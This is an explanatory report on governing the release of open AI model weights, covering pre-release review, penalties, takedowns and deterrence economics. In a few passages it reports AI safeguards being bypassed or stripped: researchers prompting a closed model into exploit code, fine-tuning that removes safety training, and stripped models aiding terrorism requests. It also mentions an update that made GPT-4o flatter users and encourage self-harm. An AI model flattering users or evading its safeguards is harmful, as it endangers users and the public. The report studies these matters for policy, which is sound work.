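# Review Before Release or Penalties After: Governing the Publication of AI Model Weights

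## Model weights, review before release, and penalties after it

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs an enormous quantity of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model becomes good at predicting which piece of text comes next. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights. To use the model, a computer splits the user's text into short units called tokens, converts them into numbers, and uses the weights to calculate, layer by layer, a probability for each possible next token. Anyone who has the weights can do this, and can also train the model further to change its behavior. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and hardware, but copying the finished file takes very little of either.

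Running the model falls somewhere in between. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in 2024, has 405 billion weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that it needs at least 810 gigabytes of memory at its original precision, or about half that when compressed, and that the processors for the compressed form cost at least $200,000. Renting the hardware is often easier than buying it. Much smaller models, including a relative of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with eight billion weights, run on a personal computer.

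Some developers publish their models' weights and some do not. People disagree about whether someone outside the company should review a dangerous model before its weights are published, or whether it is enough to penalize developers who publish weights they should have withheld.

### Closed models and open-weight releases

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, sells access to the model, and can switch that access off. Customers send requests through a chat window or their own software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes what happens between request and answer as a hidden procedure, which may involve several models and some filtering before or after them. Every request passes through the host's machines. The host can therefore watch for abuse, limit how much each customer uses, and block customers, as Solaiman and colleagues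 point out.

A developer that keeps control of its model's weights can also withdraw the whole model, and a government can force it to. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its model Fable 5 after release by imposing export controls, which the government later lifted. The order worked because Anthropic still controlled the model and could disable it.

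An open-weight release is the publication of a model's weights for anyone to download. Definitions vary slightly. *How Open Must Language Models be* also requires the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight if the public can download its weights. The looser definition suits a discussion of danger better, since a competent engineer can replace missing code far more easily than missing weights. People often call these models "open source", which is a stronger term, but most such releases leave out the training data and the training code.

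Companies decide whether to release weights model by model. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, named Google, Microsoft, Meta and the French company Mistral as developers that had released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models.

Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine the model itself and test the developer's claims about it. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records elsewhere, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt it to their own use. Publication also reduces a few large firms' control over the technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some models might enable acute forms of misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards, while others might hinder open science or concentrate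 a great deal of power if their weights stayed closed. A rule that treated all models alike would be wrong for one of these groups.

The choice to publish a model's weights is unusual because a developer cannot reverse it once others have downloaded copies. A developer that withholds the weights can still publish them later.

### Acting before and acting after

The mildest rule that applies before a release is a notice rule, which requires the developer to tell a reviewer what it will publish and when. The reviewer cannot stop the release.

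A filing rule with a waiting period goes further. The developer submits the relevant material, such as test results or the model itself, and waits a set number of days. If the reviewer doesn't object in that time, the developer can release the model. Under an approval rule, the developer can't release it until the reviewer approves. This difference matters most when the reviewer is short of staff. An overworked office lets models through without reviewing them if the rule is a waiting period, and delays harmless models if the rule requires approval.

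Pre-clearance rules bar a release until a reviewer has approved it or has let a set period pass without objecting. Requiring only notice is not pre-clearance. Filing, a looser term than either, means giving a reviewer the material in question, before or after use, and does not in itself confer approval.

Developers sometimes adopt a similar review voluntarily. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 first, access then widened, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, co-wrote that account, so it is not independent. The company also set the conditions for release and decided when it had met them. Under pre-clearance, someone else would make that decision or could at least veto it.

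An ex post sanction is a penalty imposed after the act, usually a fine, damages, or expulsion from an industry body. An authority can impose a fine for breaking a rule even if no one was harmed. Damages compensate a victim, who must show a court that there was harm and that the defendant was legally responsible for it. Expulsion deprives a company of whatever its membership was worth, which may be its whole business or next to nothing. If an expelled developer can lawfully carry on, expulsion also frees it from the body's rules.

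Building permits and speeding fines are familiar examples of the two approaches. A town requires a builder to get a permit before starting work because a bad foundation is expensive to fix once a house is on top of it, and because an inspector can review the plans in advance. Drivers don't need a permit for each trip because there are too many trips and nearly all of them end well. Instead, the police fine drivers who speed.

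Yet building and driving rules both combine review beforehand with penalties afterward. A builder who ignores the approved plans faces a fine or an order to tear the work down, and a driver has to pass a test before driving alone. Most regulation mixes the two. A permit rule needs penalties for people who build without a permit. The dispute over AI weights is therefore about whether penalties are enough on their own.

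### Self-regulatory organizations

The reviewer could be a private body instead of a government office. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves, and answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Besides punishing violations, FINRA requires its members to file some of their advertising before they use it and some afterwards. Congress has set up similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the power grid and, as Thomas notes, horse racing.

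The rules of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) have the force of law. Membership is mandatory, so a firm cannot escape the rules by resigning. A government agency supervises the SRO and can direct it or veto its actions. A member who disputes a penalty can appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. In the United States, the government must approve the rules because courts have read the Constitution to bar private bodies from making binding law alone. A trade association has no such legal backing. It can write a good code of conduct and expel firms that break it, but an expelled firm can keep operating.

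Thomas's argument for an SRO in AI is mostly practical. The people who understand the newest models work for the companies that build them, and good engineers cost around $1 million a year, more than Congress lets ordinary agencies pay. The main objection is that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want outside scrutiny of the most capable models before release, but only Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants to model it on FINRA.

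### An agreement to withhold weights

There is a more specific reason to consider an SRO for model weights. Suppose several rival developers agree that models above some level of danger, such as those that give real help to a person making a biological weapon, should stay closed. Each would prefer that nobody publish such weights. But each would also gain by publishing while the others hold back, because a free and powerful model attracts users and outside programmers and undercuts competitors' prices. Each knows the others have the same incentive. A joint promise to withhold would therefore be worthwhile but hard to keep, and the developers would want someone to enforce it.

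Part of what such an agreement needs already exists. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, covers the safety policies of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, among others. It finds that they share capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new precautions, and conditions under which the company would halt deployment. Rivals could start from these and agree on a common standard. For now, though, each company can rewrite its own policy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accuses developers of backsliding on their safety commitments over the past year. The group advocates government standards, so it is not neutral, but any promise that a company enforces on itself has this weakness.

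Joint commitments by companies have so far had little more enforcement behind them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported in September 2026 that six companies had signed a joint commitment on audits and internal controls, but no court will enforce a "morally binding" text. The same month, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report that the three companies intend to found a body modeled on FINRA but without government oversight, and noted that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Such a body would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA's penalties effective. It might also conflict with competition law, under which agreements between rivals to keep a product off the market receive close scrutiny. Thomas thinks legislation should include an antitrust exception for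 cooperation on safety.

Even with proper legal backing, the agreement would differ from most of what SROs enforce because publishing weights is irreversible. When a member breaks the rules with a closed model, the enforcer can order it to shut off access, which stops the harm from further use of that service. Thomas's plan reserves suspension after deployment for major violations. Once weights are published, such an order achieves almost nothing, because the copies keep working even after the developer takes down its download page and pays its fine. A penalty can still discourage the next developer, and the agreement may survive for later models. But for the model already published, the penalty could only have worked by deterring the developer from publishing it.

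An irreversible release is not always harmful, however. Tse and colleagues observe that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an industry letter whose many signers include Google, Meta and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The signers admit that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, because people defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A ban is more restrictive than a review, so the letter does not fully answer the case for pre-clearance, but a standard of demonstrated harm leans toward acting after release. By contrast, MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review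 Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently leaves out open-weight models, which cannot be recalled.

Supporters of pre-clearance argue that punishing breaches is inadequate because penalties come after the weights have spread, which cannot be undone. They say only a reviewer with the power to hold up a release can prevent this. Opponents argue that heavy and reliable penalties will keep most developers to the agreement, while a permission rule would delay a great many useful releases to catch a few dangerous ones.

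## Why published weights cannot be recalled

Developers usually publish a model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download them. Deleting the page stops new downloads from it, but existing copies keep working because the weights are an ordinary file that runs without contacting the developer.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over three million downloads a month for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. There are probably fewer separate copies than downloads, since one company's servers may download the same file many times, but there are still far too many for anyone to trace all the owners.

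### What a takedown reaches

Some people who download a model upload it again, under another account or on another site. To remove one of these mirrors, somebody has to find it and persuade or compel the host to delete it. A host in another country may have no obligation to do so, and anyone with a copy can put up a new mirror the next day.

Compressed versions are harder to find. Compression stores each weight less precisely, which makes the model slightly worse but lets it run on cheaper hardware. The result is a different file, often with a different name, so a search for exact copies of the original will miss it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose safety training somebody had deliberately removed. It also counts 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 for each original. The originals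 and the compressed versions mostly come from different people, so deleting an original leaves its compressed versions online.

These counts are rough because an AI model sorted the search results and nobody checked them by hand. One account that had published 936 of the compressed versions has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says copies of that account's models remain elsewhere but doesn't count them.

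Users also retrain models or merge two into one. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, treats any model that starts from another model's weights as derived from it. The study's annotators looked in a model's documentation to find its origin. An altered model is therefore hard to connect to the original if the uploader leaves the origin out. A takedown order would also have to specify how much retraining turns a forbidden model into a new one.

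Takedowns do not remove copies on private computers. A court could order someone known to have a copy to delete it, but nobody keeps a list of who has one.

Revoking the license changes what people may lawfully do with the weights but leaves every copy in place. Some licenses, including the widely used Apache 2.0, grant rights that the developer cannot revoke. Where the developer can revoke the license, a bank or a hospital would probably comply because it has a lot to lose, but a criminal would not. Licenses are hard to enforce even before they are revoked. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although Meta's license prohibited it.

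Withdrawing a model still has some effect. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when hosts stop serving it. 10a Labs found that the number of new applications built on models without safety training tracked how easy those models were to install more closely than how many were uploaded. Of the 1,643 applications it found, 43% mentioned one registry from which users can install a model with a single command, and only 14% mentioned direct downloads from Hugging Face. Removing a model from the most convenient places would therefore deter many casual users, which is the best argument for putting controls on hosts. It would not deter someone willing to spend an afternoon looking for a copy, as a person planning a serious attack probably would be.

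### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024 researchers at Microsoft published a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. According to Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a check for harmful or offensive output, because they were unfamiliar with a new release process. By the time they deleted the model, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing code. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could remove it from the internet.

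OctoAI, a company that ran open models for paying customers, also had a copy of WizardLM-2 and was already offering it when Microsoft withdrew the model. It kept its copy long enough to run the missing tests and publish *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. About ten days after the deletion, the GitHub user ethanc8 (2024) posted a list of mirrors, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, and asked others to add more. The user warned that nobody had verified that the mirrors matched the originals, so the deletion had removed the only copy whose origin users could be sure of while leaving the others available.

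Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a report in The Information that Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication. This internal pre-clearance failed because the researchers could upload the weights without the board's approval. An outside reviewer would face the same problem unless something physically prevented the upload or the penalty for skipping review made developers careful.

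### Disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can do much more about a closed model than about one whose weights have been published, as the US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

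On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using two of its models. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The Commerce Department had imposed a license requirement on exports of the models to any foreign person (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. ABC News reported the shutdown within hours (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

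The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to withdraw a product with hundreds of millions of users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. These results come from the company's own tests of its own product, though it adds that government testers agreed the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

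Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests than before. The government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1, as independently reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

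Because Anthropic had kept the weights, it could add a classifier that users couldn't remove and restore access for some customers before others. The shutdown was also reversible, so if the government was wrong, as Anthropic argues, its mistake took away users' access for less than three weeks.

Developers use the same control without a government order. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights.

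### Whether safeguards survive modification

Nobody can recall a published model, which would matter less if it kept its safeguards. Only safeguards built into the weights have a chance of lasting, because anyone running the model on their own machine can leave out a separate program like Anthropic's classifier.

Safeguards built into open-weight models have not lasted well so far. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) subjected 21 such models to nine kinds of modification and scored their responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. It excluded modifications that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10%, because a much less capable model is of little use to an attacker. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one of the remaining modifications, including five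 versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The models were small, with at most eight billion weights, and a convincing answer may still be incorrect. Even so, the results for all 21 models are strong evidence that safeguards of this kind do not withstand modification.

*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports a pilot study in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two of them were versions whose safety training somebody had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, though two models are a small sample. The study also found large gaps in the original safeguards, since only 57% of all the answers were full refusals.

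Developers might do better by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts on hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. At its strictest, the filter discarded about one document in twelve. The models performed as well on unrelated subjects as models trained on unfiltered data, and filtering took less than 1% of the computation used in training. When the researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, the safeguard held through 300 million tokens of retraining, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But that is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens used to train each model, and a determined, well-funded attacker could retrain on far more.

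The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied documents. Casper and colleagues add that filtering seems to work for entire fields of science but not for general tendencies, such as a model's readiness to refuse. Filtering may not suit computer security at all, because attacking a system and defending it require much of the same knowledge.

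Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, instead confine each hazardous subject to a separate part of the model, called a module, which the developer can remove. They designed this so that a company could give different customers different abilities. A developer could presumably also publish the model without its virology module and so keep control of the most dangerous part. In the paper's tests, removing a module held up against retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than trying to erase the knowledge from a finished model. But the largest model had five billion weights, and the retraining used only about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the missing ability.

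A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes methods for reducing the risks of open-weight models as immature. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing safeguards harder. For now, a reviewer should probably assume that users will remove whatever safeguards a published model has. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends assessing the worst case by testing what a model can do after malicious retraining.

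### When irreversibility matters less

The inability to recall a model matters little if the model offers only abilities that people can already get from other models with public weights. A closed model of the same ability is not a fair comparison, because its developer can monitor how it is used and shut it off.

The danger added by publishing a model's weights depends on how the model compares with those people can already download, but it is easy to compare it with the best closed models instead. The Chinese company Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026, and published its weights on July 27. Between those dates, British and American government testers examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps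 of a 32-step attack, while the most capable American systems completed 28.5. These figures put Kimi K3 clearly behind the best closed models, but they don't show whether it was ahead of the models already available to download.

The argument also can't justify the first release at a new level of danger. After that release, later developers can all correctly say that they are adding little. A reviewer who cares about irreversibility should therefore be strictest with the first model to reach a new level and can be more lenient with later models at that level.

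A published model can remain dangerous after better ones replace it. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about six to twelve months, according to estimates that Casper and colleagues cite, and most users switch when something better comes out. But a criminal needs only a model that is good enough. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, it can still do so after a better one is released. In computer security, old models do become less dangerous, because defenders gradually fix the flaws those models can find. Meanwhile, hardware gets cheaper, so more people can afford to run an old model each year.

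A large model's size limits misuse for a while. The largest open-weight models need so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk. *Guardrails Under Test* replies that if just one such group runs a stripped model as an online service, anyone with an account can use it. Both points seem right, though an online service is easier to find and shut down than thousands of private copies.

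Whether defenses can catch up depends on the danger. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, although its customers may take much longer to install the fix. Defenses against biological threats take much longer to develop. The industry letter in support of open weights argued that defenders need wide access to capable models. In a July 2026 response, Anthropic said it was at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. It gave the example of a model that helps someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, when defending against the virus would take several years even if everything went well. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it sells closed models that compete with open ones, but it denied ever advocating a ban and wanted testing before release to settle the question.

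### Dangers that come to light late

Irreversibility matters most when nobody knows at the time of release that a model is dangerous. Özcan and colleagues warn that this could easily happen, because too few people are tracking and testing for dangerous abilities in advance. Even a careful test only measures what a model can do with the techniques known at the time, and users later retrain the model, connect it to other software, and find better ways to prompt it.

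The developer of a published model also has trouble noticing problems, because it has no records of what people do with the weights on their own machines. If it learns of a problem, it can publish a corrected version, but as Tse and colleagues point out, that helps only the users who install it. Anyone who wants the dangerous behavior will keep the old version.

Because published weights cannot be recalled, developers have reason to test more strictly before publishing them than before selling access, and Tse and colleagues recommend stricter thresholds for that reason. Developers also have reason to offer limited access for some time first, so that problems can surface while they can still decide not to publish. Waiting has what economists call option value, though it also delays the benefits of release.

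### Irreversible releases and irreversible harm

A release can be irreversible without doing any harm. Nobody can recall WizardLM-2, yet none of the accounts of its withdrawal mentions anyone hurt by it.

Closed models can also do permanent harm before anyone switches them off. The public had Fable 5 for three days before the shutdown, and users kept their knowledge of any vulnerabilities they found in that time. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but it could not undo an injury to anyone the update had encouraged to self-harm. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths. Some of those attacks might have happened anyway.

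The abilities of a closed model can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Anthropic believes that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Switching off the original model has no effect on models already distilled from it, and nobody can recall a distilled model if its weights are public.

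A developer who can shut off a model can limit how long the harm continues. This helps a lot against fraud, where many small crimes add up over months or years and the developer can step in early. It helps much less against a single attack that kills thousands of people, because the worst has already happened by the time anyone can respond, whether the model was open or closed. The case for reviewing closed models before release rests on this second kind of danger. Anthropic supports mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

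## How large a penalty would have to be to deter a release

Nobody can recall published weights, so a penalty for publishing them prevents harm only if the developer expects the penalty and keeps the model closed because of it. A developer will compare what it would gain by publishing with what it might lose, and a fine that sounds severe may be far too small to change its decision.

### The deterrence condition

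The usual way to make this comparison comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person breaks the law when doing so has a higher expected value than anything else the person could do with the same time and resources. Suppose a developer would gain B dollars by publishing weights in breach of a rule, and an authority would then impose a penalty of F dollars with probability p. If the developer escapes the penalty, it keeps B. If it doesn't, it keeps B − F. On average it ends up with

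(1 − p) × B + p × (B − F) = B − pF

The developer therefore does better to keep the model closed only if pF is greater than B, which is the deterrence condition. A $10 million fine that an authority imposes one time in ten has an expected cost of $1 million, so it deters only developers that would gain less than $1 million.

The probability p is the chance that a release ends with the developer paying a fine. Someone has to notice the release and trace it to the developer, and the authority then has to prove a violation and collect the fine. If each of the four steps succeeds nine times in ten, p is only about two-thirds.

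The formula treats a certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as equally bad. Becker also allowed for people who dislike risk and find the gamble worse, and for people who like risk and find it better. He cited evidence from seven kinds of serious crime that a higher chance of conviction usually deterred people more than a heavier punishment did, which in the model means that offenders like risk. Companies may behave differently, but a young company whose investors hope for an enormous success and expect most of their other investments to fail may well like risk too.

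If deterrence were the only aim, Becker wrote, a government could bring the probability of punishment, p, close to 1 and set the punishment, F, above the gain. But police and courts cost money, so if only the product of p and F matters, it is cheaper to catch very few offenders and punish them enormously. That approach needs an F that can grow without limit. For AI developers, the statute's maximum fine and the company's assets both limit F, so deterrence depends more on p.

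Delay weakens a penalty further, because the benefits of a release begin at once and the developer has the use of its money until it pays. If the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, a fine paid in five years deters as much as an immediate fine 62% of the size, and a fine paid in ten years deters as much as one 39% of the size. Delays this long are possible under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which gives the Commission five years from the end of a violation to fine the developer of a general-purpose AI model. Each step in the Commission's investigation restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission may act much faster.

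A self-regulatory organization can also expel the developer. If M is the value of membership to the developer, the condition becomes p × (F + M) > B, with F and M both reduced for any delay. M is large only if the developer needs its membership to do business. Developers might also doubt that the organization would expel a large member whose customers depend on it.

### What a developer gains by publishing

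Developers usually let people download open weights for free, so most of B is indirect. People who build products on a model may later pay its developer for hosting or support. Releasing weights also helps with hiring, because researchers often prefer to work where outsiders can see and use what they make. A widely used model brings prestige and can persuade investors that the company is a serious competitor. Undercutting rivals' prices may be worth a lot to a company that makes its money elsewhere, since it loses little if AI models become cheap.

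Some developers also believe that powerful AI should belong to everyone, and they might publish even at a financial loss. In the formula, this conviction is part of B, measured by the money they would give up for it. Outsiders cannot look this amount up, and for a few people it may be more than any fine.

Becker compares an offense with the offender's best alternative. For a developer, the alternative is usually to sell access to the same model, so B is the value of publishing the model minus the value of keeping it closed. A market leader that earns billions from a closed model would probably lose by publishing it, and needs no penalty to deter it. A company several months behind the leaders, with few paying customers, would give up much less by publishing. Developers just behind the leaders are therefore likely to be the most tempted to break an agreement, and many of them would also lose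 less if they were expelled.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that membership is worth $300 million to a developer and the maximum fine is $1 million. A developer that loses its membership and pays the maximum fine is then out $301 million. That is the expected penalty if punishment is certain. If the chance of punishment is one-half, the expected penalty is $150.5 million. The table compares these penalties with the value of two releases, one worth $200 million to the developer and one worth $400 million, and adds a case in which punishment is certain but comes five years late.

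| Chance of punishment | Expected penalty | Does a $200m release go ahead? | Does a $400m release go ahead? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $150.5m | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | $301m | No | Yes |
| 1, after five years at 10% | about $187m | Yes | Yes |

Raising p from one-half to 1 would deter the $200 million release, but not if punishment were delayed by five years. None of the cases in the table would deter the $400 million release, which would require a fine of more than $100 million if punishment were certain and more than $500 million if its probability were one-half.

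The fine adds almost nothing to deterrence in this example. Without the threat of expulsion, a certain and immediate fine of $1 million would deter only developers that expected to gain less than $1 million from the release.

### The maximum fines in current law

The $1 million figure comes from state statutes. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois has adopted the same two amounts, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In all three states, only the attorney general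 can sue for these penalties.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | $1m | $1m |
| New York RAISE Act | $1m | $3m |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1m | $3m |
| EU AI Act | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |

The California and New York penalties apply to missing or false documents, unreported incidents, and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. Publishing a dangerous model is not in itself a violation. If a developer promises in its framework to keep such a model closed and publishes it anyway, the penalty for a first offense is at most $1 million. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue are subject to these penalties, so that maximum is less than such a company's average daily revenue.

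One release could involve several violations. In New York, a developer that published no report, made a false statement about the risks and ignored its own framework might owe $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other two, or $7 million in all. The state has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement identifying the company and its owners. These amounts may be enough to deter missing paperwork, since a company gains little by skipping a report, but they could not by themselves deter a release worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

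Earlier versions of these laws had higher limits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives New York's limits before the amendment as $10 million and $30 million, and a California State Assembly analysis lists a cut from $10 million among the changes to SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that law's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used in training, with a maximum of 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones. These limits would have risen as models became more expensive to train.

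The EU's limit is much higher for large companies. It is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. The power to impose these fines begins on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, which would deter a release worth €200 million if the chance of paying in full were above two-thirds.

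Actual fines may be well below the maximum. The Commission has to find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and to consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The chance of any fine depends partly on the AI Office's staffing. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organization Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate for enforcement, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

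Turnover is also a poor guide to what a young AI company might gain from a release. Investors may value a company at €20 billion when it has a turnover of €200 million. Its maximum fine would be €15 million, while a successful release might add billions to its valuation.

### Developers that cannot pay

Legislators could raise the maximum, but a company can't pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when people or firms may cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one, because either would take everything. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. The term can also cover a large firm if the possible harm is large enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that considers building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

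Shavell found that judgment-proof firms take part in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. Both effects apply to a developer deciding whether to publish weights. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm and would gain the developer $50 million. The expected harm is $100 million, twice the gain, so the developer ought to keep the model closed. But if the developer has only $500 million, its expected liability is 1% of that, or $5 million, which is less than its gain, so it publishes.

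Suppose that a $20 million safety measure would halve the risk. It would reduce the expected harm by $50 million, so it is well worth the cost. But it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $2.5 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

The legal standard affects how rich a company must be before it takes care. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell showed that the negligence rule gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because taking care removes its liability. Under strict liability, a developer with $2.5 billion that has decided to publish the model would not adopt the $20 million measure, because doing so would only reduce its expected payment from $25 million to $12.5 million, saving less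 than the measure costs. Under negligence, it would adopt the measure if courts treated it as proper care, because its expected payment would fall from $25 million to nothing.

Under a negligence rule, a developer that has taken proper care pays nothing for the risk that remains, even if it should not have published the model at all. Courts may also find it hard to decide what proper care means for open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and there are few earlier cases.

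Fines also add little deterrence once they exceed what a company owns. Raising the maximum fine from $1 million to $10 billion would have a large effect on companies that own billions. For a company that owns $50 million, a $10 billion fine would be hardly more of a deterrent than a $50 million fine. An essay in Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. A developer already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to prevent the harm from getting worse.

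### Insurance

One response is to require developers to buy liability insurance before they publish. In the example above, an insurer covering the full $10 billion would charge about $100 million, plus its own costs, for a 1% risk. A developer that stood to gain $50 million would then keep the model closed. If the insurer halved the premium for developers that adopted the $20 million safety measure, one that stood to gain $80 million would adopt it, pay $70 million in all and publish. On these figures, both developers would make the right decision. Few judgment-proof developers would buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

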